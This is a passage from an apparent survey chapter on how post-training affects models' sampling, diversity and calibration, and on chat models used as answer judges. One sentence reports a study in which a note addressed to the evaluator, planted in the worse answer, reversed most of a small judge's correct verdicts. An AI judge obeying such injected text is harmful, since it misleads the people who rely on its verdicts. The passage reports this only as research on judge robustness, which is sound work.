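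Almost all of the improvement came with SFT. The base model's habit of rambling can't explain its failures, because the test measured only which candidate word scored highest. But we can't tell from comparing checkpoints which part of SFT helped, because the examples, their format and the extra training all changed at once. The comparison also covers only one model, and some of the files behind the counts aren't public.

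The probe results also don't prove that SFT created the information. The base model may have stored it in a form that was harder for the probe to read. In a different experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a probe retrained at every checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so part of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe. This is a reason to be cautious about Pandere and colleagues' suggestion that tools developed on base models should transfer directly to their tuned versions.

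A probe can find the correct answer when the model answers wrongly, even if that information did reach the model's output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always chooses A, but B's score always indicates which answer is correct. In the same way, a judge that always gives the same verdict could still have informative scores.

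### Where variety disappears

SFT and DPO usually make answers less varied, even if they make hidden states vary in more directions. Both can happen because effective rank compares the states for different texts, while studies of variety compare repeated answers to the same prompt. A model can distinguish prompts more finely and still answer each one in nearly the same way every time.

Karouzos and colleagues, who found the large drops in diversity at SFT in Olmo 3, also followed the later stages. Averaged over 15 tasks, the changes in how much answers differed in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, were:

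| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two versions lost diversity at different stages of training but ended with nearly the same amount. Think had already lost so much at SFT that DPO had little left to remove. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity, but they solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with about 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They probably kept their diversity partly because training had changed them so little.

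Making Think answer without its written reasoning didn't restore the lost diversity, so the loss is in the trained weights and isn't a side effect of the reasoning format.

Losing diversity is desirable when the lost answers are wrong, so the researchers measured the drop in diversity among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all of it came from eliminating errors. Between 57% and 64% remained in mathematics, and 83% remained on the instruction-following test IFEval.

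This affects majority voting, the common technique of sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 samples, voting improved the base model's result on grade-school mathematics by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse. Sampling a tuned judge's verdict 16 times may likewise add little, and if the judge consistently gives the same wrong verdict, the agreement will make it look well supported.

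Different models' answers can also become more alike in meaning during post-training. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage. The distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, while their opening phrases, closing phrases and use of headings grew further apart. These differences in style may make two models seem more independent than they are in content.

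### Tuned models as poor samplers

Asking a model for a random choice directly tests its output probabilities, because the right distribution is known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78% of the time. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time.

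They measured the error as the total variation distance between the target probabilities p and the observed frequencies q:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A perfect match scores 0. Always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B scores 0.30. The average errors over five targets were:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
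| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The gaps were calculated from unrounded averages. In all three families, the tuned models did worse overall than their base models, though the base models weren't good samplers either and the tuned Llama did better than its base model on one target. Preference training can't be the only cause, because Mistral's developers say their model had supervised training without RLHF. In OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR.

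More training of any kind might have had this effect, so Jang and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same base model pretrained on trillions more tokens. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's.

They also varied the amount of tuning directly. If θ_base and θ_tuned are the parameters of the two models, then

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

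gives the base model when α is 0, the tuned model when α is 1, and a mixture in between. At 1.25, the model has moved a quarter further than the developers took it. With the same prompt throughout, the error for OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint rose from 0.236 at α = 0 to 0.317 at 1 and 0.410 at 1.25. For Qwen it rose from 0.198 to 0.459 and then 0.519. The probability of the most likely answer rose as well, for Qwen from 0.59 to 0.95.

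This is better evidence than comparing released checkpoints, because the researchers controlled the weight change and kept everything else fixed. It links the poor sampling to the tuning update but doesn't identify which examples or part of the training caused it.

Raising the temperature doesn't fix the problem. The software divides all the scores by the temperature before it picks a token, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random. On some targets, GPT-4o's top two answers had scores more than 14 apart. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

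GPT-4o's average error was 0.03 when it could describe the distribution in a single answer, compared with 0.52 when it had to sample. But the instructions had stated the target, so the model could mostly repeat it. A test on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys is more informative, because GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered. Its error was 0.22 when it gave the estimate directly and 0.46 when it answered in the role of 100 simulated respondents, one at a time.

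If 70 of 100 people would prefer answer A, a model judge might choose A in all 100 runs. Counting its verdicts would then overstate how much people agree. Asking the model to estimate what share of people would prefer A may work better, provided someone checks its estimates against real votes.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.8. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

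$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in group m. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.9 but are right only 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters that had only gone through pretraining. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration considerably worse.

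Models trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated in the same study. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also found that post-training worsened calibration, a result later papers regularly cite, including *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). But a model can still be well calibrated after post-training. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to medical exam questions that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

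The training objectives suggest a reason for the damage. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and A is the correct answer to 70% of them. If it gives A a probability of p, the average loss in next-token prediction is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at p = 0.7, so the training favors accurate probabilities. If a correct answer instead earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the best p below 1, but a weak penalty lowers it only slightly. At β = 0.1, the best probability for A is still about 0.99.

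*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. It compares Mistral 7B with two models derived from it, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. Unlike SFT, DPO uses a different type of loss from pretraining. Other evidence suggests that earlier training is partly responsible, including a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes. The causes may well differ between training recipes.

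Reward models can also discourage expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model from the Open Assistant project on answers with different wording. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and those that expressed doubt scored −1.86. Most benchmarks also discourage doubt, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

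The most direct recent measurements come from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They ran each tuned model with and without its chat template, which separates the effect of the training from that of the format. The calibration errors were:

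| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but roughly tripled the calibration error, and the template increased that error somewhat further. Within each family, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one. The comparison covers only base models and finished assistants, so it doesn't show which stage of tuning increased the error.

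### Asking for confidence in words

A user can also ask a model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in its answers were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities. For a while, this looked like a convenient way around the damage RLHF does to calibration.

The 2026 results are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the models' confidence as a stated percentage, as a phrase such as "somewhat high", and as the probability the models gave to a true-or-false judgment. The tuned models were worse calibrated than the base models on all three measures. Stated percentages were especially poor, with an error of 0.68 for the tuned Qwen3 30B. The test was harder than the 2023 one because the models had to rate all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones.

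The researchers also placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The models' average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on the method. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that models rate their own samples as more plausible, but their models lacked the markers that a chat template supplies to show who wrote each piece of text.

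Judges usually receive the answers they grade inside the user's message, which is the better of these two cases. The overconfidence matters more when an assistant checks its own answer later in the same conversation.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to use a single temperature for all answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 made their RLHF models fairly well calibrated on several tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for two answers become about 0.71 and 0.29. The favored answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

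One temperature may not suit every case, because RLHF can distort some predictions more than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small add-on trained to predict a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *DiCal* (2026) also corrects confidence without changing the model's parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues change only the prompt, presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method.

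With labeled examples, a researcher can also fit a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that confidence level. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) did this for models that rate texts, a task close to judging. The curve reduced GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 0.329 to 0.031 on a dataset of humorous headlines and from 0.624 to 0.005 on a dataset about emotion. Because the starting errors differed so much, a correction fitted to one task could be badly wrong for another.

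### A judge's probability as a degree of confidence

Suppose a company uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and a person reviews every verdict with a probability below 0.8. If the model gives nearly all its verdicts a probability above 0.95, people will review almost none of them, including the wrong ones. The company can find out how often these high-probability verdicts are right only by checking a sample from its own task.

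That check should also cover the wording of the prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. A probability from a single judging prompt may therefore partly reflect the prompt's wording.

Whether tuning appears to help or hurt a model can also depend on which probability the researcher reads. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, gave models pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They compared the log-probabilities of the two sentences, and separately asked the model which one was more plausible. Tuning lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 82% to 73% when they compared log-probabilities, but raised it from 63% to 84% when they asked directly.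 In the other models, tuning changed the log-probabilities little, and asking directly gave results no better than chance.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a judge's confidence useful. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the verdicts that need checking. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Always reporting 50% gives a score of 0.25. After the correction on the headline dataset, GPT-5-mini's score was 0.235. Its confidence now matched its accuracy on average but was still of little use for finding the wrong ratings.

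## How a chat model is used as a judge

A chat model judges answers in response to an ordinary request. Software inserts a question and one or more answers into a fixed prompt, the model replies, and the software searches the reply for a verdict. Some steps depend on whether the model can tell a good answer from a bad one, and others on whether it follows the prompt's instructions.

### One judgment, step by step

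The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues begins by telling the model to act as an impartial judge. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as the criteria, and tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The user's question follows, and then the two answers, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B, with lines marking where each starts and ends. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff still used a very similar instruction in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026).

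The model then writes a short explanation, followed by its verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation has to come first to affect the verdict rather than just justify it. The verdict must be A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets, and the software searches for exactly that pattern, a step called parsing. It then sends the request again with the answers in the opposite order.

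Whether a judge gives its verdict in the required format depends almost entirely on how well it follows instructions. When Zheng and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as a judge, it broke the format in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. It often wrote something like "Answer A is better than answer B", which a person would understand but the software couldn't parse. Training can discourage this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that was trained with a lower reward for any unparseable verdict than for any parseable one, even a wrong one.

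Failed parsing can also distort a study without anyone noticing. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated their verdicts. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger model, accuracy rose by about 32 points between the first round and the last. But the software recorded an "A" whenever it couldn't parse a first-round verdict, so some of the improvement may have come from better formatting. Nobody can measure how much, because the software didn't save the replies.

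Even a verdict in the right format may not match the model's reasoning. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judge Reliability Harness* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently returned a score inconsistent with its own explanation, and they replaced it with another model for that test.

Researchers can avoid parsing a written verdict by reading the log-probabilities of the possible verdicts, as Ba, Mancenido and Pan do in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026). Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.32 and "B" 0.08, with the rest going to other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.20. The model no longer has to write in a particular format, but it still has to infer from the prompt what the two letters stand for. Many companies don't provide log-probabilities, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes note in *Reliability without Validity* (2026).

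Following instructions can also be a weakness in a judge, because the answers it compares may contain instructions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) edited the worse answer in each pair to include a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts by Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, but only 0.4% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning.

### Choices, scores and reference answers

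In a pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two answers. This works well when the answers differ only slightly in quality, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing 6 models takes 15 pairs per question, and comparing 20 takes 190.

In single-answer scoring, the judge gives one answer a score, such as 7 out of 10, so 20 models need only 20 judgments per question. This method produces more ties, because two answers of different quality can easily get the same score. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into choices between answers. These choices matched GPT-4's pairwise verdicts 97% of the time when neither method gave a tie, but only 70% of the time with ties included. They also expected a change of judge to affect scores more than pairwise choices.

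Scales with many levels may be less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. Dev and colleagues tested judges with changes that shouldn't affect a grade, such as paraphrasing a text or altering its spacing. These changes affected judges more when they scored student essays from 1 to 6 than when they decided whether a response was harmful. Layout changes often had a larger effect than paraphrasing. Each test used only about ten texts, so a single changed score could move a result by about ten percentage points.

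In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct answer, and the judge checks the other answers against it. This can be combined with either of the other methods. It leaves the judge less to work out for itself, but it requires a trustworthy reference, which doesn't exist for requests such as writing a poem.

### Swapping the answers

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y. It gives X a probability of 0.80 when X comes first and 0.40 when X comes second. The answers haven't changed, so the difference is the effect of position.

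One way to combine the two results is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{0.80}{0.20} + \log\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right] = \frac{1.386 - 0.405}{2} \approx 0.490$$

The logistic function turns 0.490 back into a probability of about 0.62 for X. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, averaging removes it exactly. In this example the amount is about 0.90, so coming first multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.4. Ba and colleagues use a more elaborate log-odds model, with separate terms for the answers, the judge and changes such as swapping the answers' order.

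Zheng and colleagues recommend the more conservative rule of declaring a winner only if the same answer wins in both orders. Here each answer wins when it comes first, so the result is a tie. For large studies, they also suggest choosing the order at random and judging each pair only once. The bias then tends to cancel out across many comparisons, but any single verdict may still be due to position.

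The choice of rule can change a judge's measured accuracy. If X is the correct answer, this judgment is right under averaging but a tie under the conservative rule, and some benchmarks count such ties as errors.

### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study is the main reason people came to trust chat models as judges. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning, math and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

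The researchers also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The table shows how often judges and people agreed, using first-turn results for MT-Bench:

| Comparison | MT-Bench, no ties | MT-Bench, with ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% | 87% | 64% |
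| GPT-3.5 and a person | – | – | 83% | 54% |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 85% | 54% | 84% | 53% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% | – | – |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

The well-known figure of more than 80% comes from the columns that exclude ties. The researchers counted a pair as a tie if the judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped, so those columns exclude these pairs too. Excluding them makes the weaker judges look almost as good as GPT-4, although they had far fewer usable verdicts.

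GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean it judges better than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. So a judge that usually sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Agreement also depended on the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

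When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or its explanations may simply have been persuasive.

To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders:

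| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The test was hard because the answers were similar. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. Its consistency was higher on math and coding questions (86%) than on writing (42%). Some of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A", since renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but didn't noticeably improve its agreement with people.

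The repeated-list test measured verbosity bias, the tendency to favor longer answers. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

The evidence for self-preference was less clear. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and the judges favored some other models too. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

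As a judge, GPT-4 also made mistakes on math problems it could solve. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 got the correct total, $280, when asked to solve it. When asked to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it correctly worked out the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct.

The researchers tested this with ten math questions, each judged in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6, although it sometimes copied an error from the answers it was shown. Asking it to solve the problem in a separate request, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced the failures to 3. These rates are rough because there were only ten questions, but the improvement is large. GPT-4 already had the ability it needed,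 but seeing a wrong answer interfered with it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who flip coins will agree on half of all pairwise choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often the two judges agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both judges choose A half the time, p_e is 0.5, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

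The same 80% agreement can even be worse than chance. If both judges choose A 90% of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people would give a kappa of 0.70 if verdicts were evenly split. Its 66% agreement with ties included would give about 0.49 if all three outcomes were equally common.

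Norman and colleagues report kappas for 21 judges on MT-Bench that average 38.6 points lower than the raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 with a chance rate of one-half and 0.77 with a rate of one-third. The raw figures omit pairs that people called ties, while the kappas seem to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreement over ties.

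### Reliability in 2026

Norman and colleagues published the broadest recent audit in June 2026, covering about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. They turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning where possible, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

A judge's ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench. This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences changed the order. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Yang and colleagues also found no single best judge across their four datasets. GLM-5.1 led on two, and MiniMax M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro led on one each.

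Some judges were consistent but biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But the share of comparisons won by the answer in position A was 19 percentage points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away. Repeating a prompt can't reveal this bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. The researchers also had the software pick the most likely token every time, which makes identical verdicts more likely.

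A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two older judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 300 short responses three times each. They gave the same score all three times for more than 90% of responses, but their scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.34 and 0.28).

Position bias is much smaller in the strongest judges. In Norman and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the answers changed about 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 13% and 38%. Lukassen and colleagues found that five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts after a swap.

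The evidence on verbosity is harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt and existing answers, so this doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately pads an answer. Yang and colleagues did add padding, and their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which is still not negligible.

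Padding can also count against an answer if the judge penalizes long-windedness. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this, because the judge would still pick the better one. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another.

Using several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B on each item, which raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing different models helps only if their errors differ. In Ba and colleagues' tests, the majority verdict of 17 judges differed from the human vote on 34% of Chatbot Arena items.

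### Finding the correct answer

People's votes are a poor standard for questions that most people can't answer. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly. Because one model wrote both responses in a pair, a judge gets little help from differences in style.

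They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

RewardBench 2 is a broader test in which the judge has to find the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25%. Subramanian used a sample of 300 of its items, along with all of JudgeBench:

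| Judge | Study | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues | 56.6% | – |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Tan and colleagues | 80.9% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Subramanian | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Subramanian | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Subramanian | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | Subramanian | 94.7% | 88.5% |

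The two studies' JudgeBench scores aren't strictly comparable, because Subramanian averaged over both response orders, which is more lenient toward judges with position bias than counting every contradiction as an error. The gain from reasoning is still clear within his study. It also appears in a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose JudgeBench score rose from 65.6% to 84.0% when it could reason first, although that run used only one order.

 

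For the models Tan and colleagues examined, judging a pair of responses to a problem was about as hard as solving it. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. It judged better than it solved in math (75.0% against 58.9%), perhaps because an error is easier to spot than to avoid, but it solved better than it judged in coding (73.8% against 59.5%).

Models also had particular trouble with their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs GPT-4o had written, but 44.8% on a set built the same way from Claude's own answers. The Claude pairs were harder for other models too, though GPT-4o's score fell by less than three points.

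A reference answer can make up for much of what a judge doesn't know. Subramanian also tested 14 specialized judges that return a probability without writing any text. Given a short reference answer from GPT-5.6, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, close to the scores of the chat models that reasoned at length.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the four main chat models in Subramanian's study but also the worst calibrated. Its stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.087, compared with 0.038 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

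## Whether judging comes from pretraining or post-training

A judge has to return a usable verdict, tell better answers from worse, and apply a standard that people share. Researchers have tested base models on all three abilities, often alongside a post-trained version of the same model. Base models tend to do badly when they have to write a verdict or fill in a scoring form, but some compare answers well when the question is posed as text to continue.

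### Multiple choice in Constitutional AI

Anthropic used base models as judges as early as 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They first tested whether language models could recognize the better of two responses in 438 pairs. Earlier work supplied 221 of the pairs, and the other 217 were new and harder, mostly testing subtle points about harm. In some of the new pairs, the worse response was merely evasive.

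The researchers presented each pair to the base models as a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities of the two options. They compared the results with those of a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on several hundred thousand human choices. The base models came close to the preference model's accuracy without any preference training. Their accuracy rose with size, and extrapolating this trend suggested that base models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference model. The researchers wrote and ranked the pairs themselves, so the test measured agreement with Anthropic's staff.

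They then had a base model label 182,831 pairs of responses to harmful prompts. Each labeling prompt contained the conversation, a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, the two responses as lettered options, and the words "The answer is:". One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Several solved examples came first, so the most likely continuation was the letter of an option. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave the two options as the label.

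A preference model was trained on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the rest of the training worked as in RLHF. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than ones trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, while the people who made the older labels had probably preferred them. People still supplied the principles, the solved examples and every helpfulness label.

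When the researchers wanted the judge to reason in writing first, they switched to a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness, because it wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually ended by naming an option, which pushed that option's probability close to 1. A preference model that learns from a probability p moves toward a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)) between the two responses, which is 4.6 for a probability of 0.99 and 0.41 for 0.60. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, which had not been necessary with the base model, and the assistant's responses became less extreme.

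### Labels that predict one another

The base model in Constitutional AI had solved examples to copy. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed even those. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a base model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. For judging, each item is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label is true or false. ICM looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

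$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label y_i for item x_i when its prompt contains all the other labeled items. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α balances the two terms. Without the second term, ICM could get a high score by giving every item the same label, and it nearly always did so on comparisons of responses.

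Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests (cheating on the checks for a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Ruling out contradictions leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of them favor honest behavior in one comparison and dishonest behavior in the other, so neither label helps predict the other. The remaining two are consistent, but one rates lying and cheating as more harmless, which conflicts with what the model learned about the word "harmless". The set that favors honesty and correct code gets the highest score.

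Trying every set of labels is impossible for thousands of items, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives eight items random labels and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks an item and assigns the label the model considers most likely, given the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the new set if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it accepts the set with probability exp(Δ/T).

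T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. With the researchers' settings, ICM would accept a drop of 2 in the score about 82% of the time at the first step and 21% of the time at the thousandth. The search can therefore undo bad labels early on. It can also relabel items it has already labeled.

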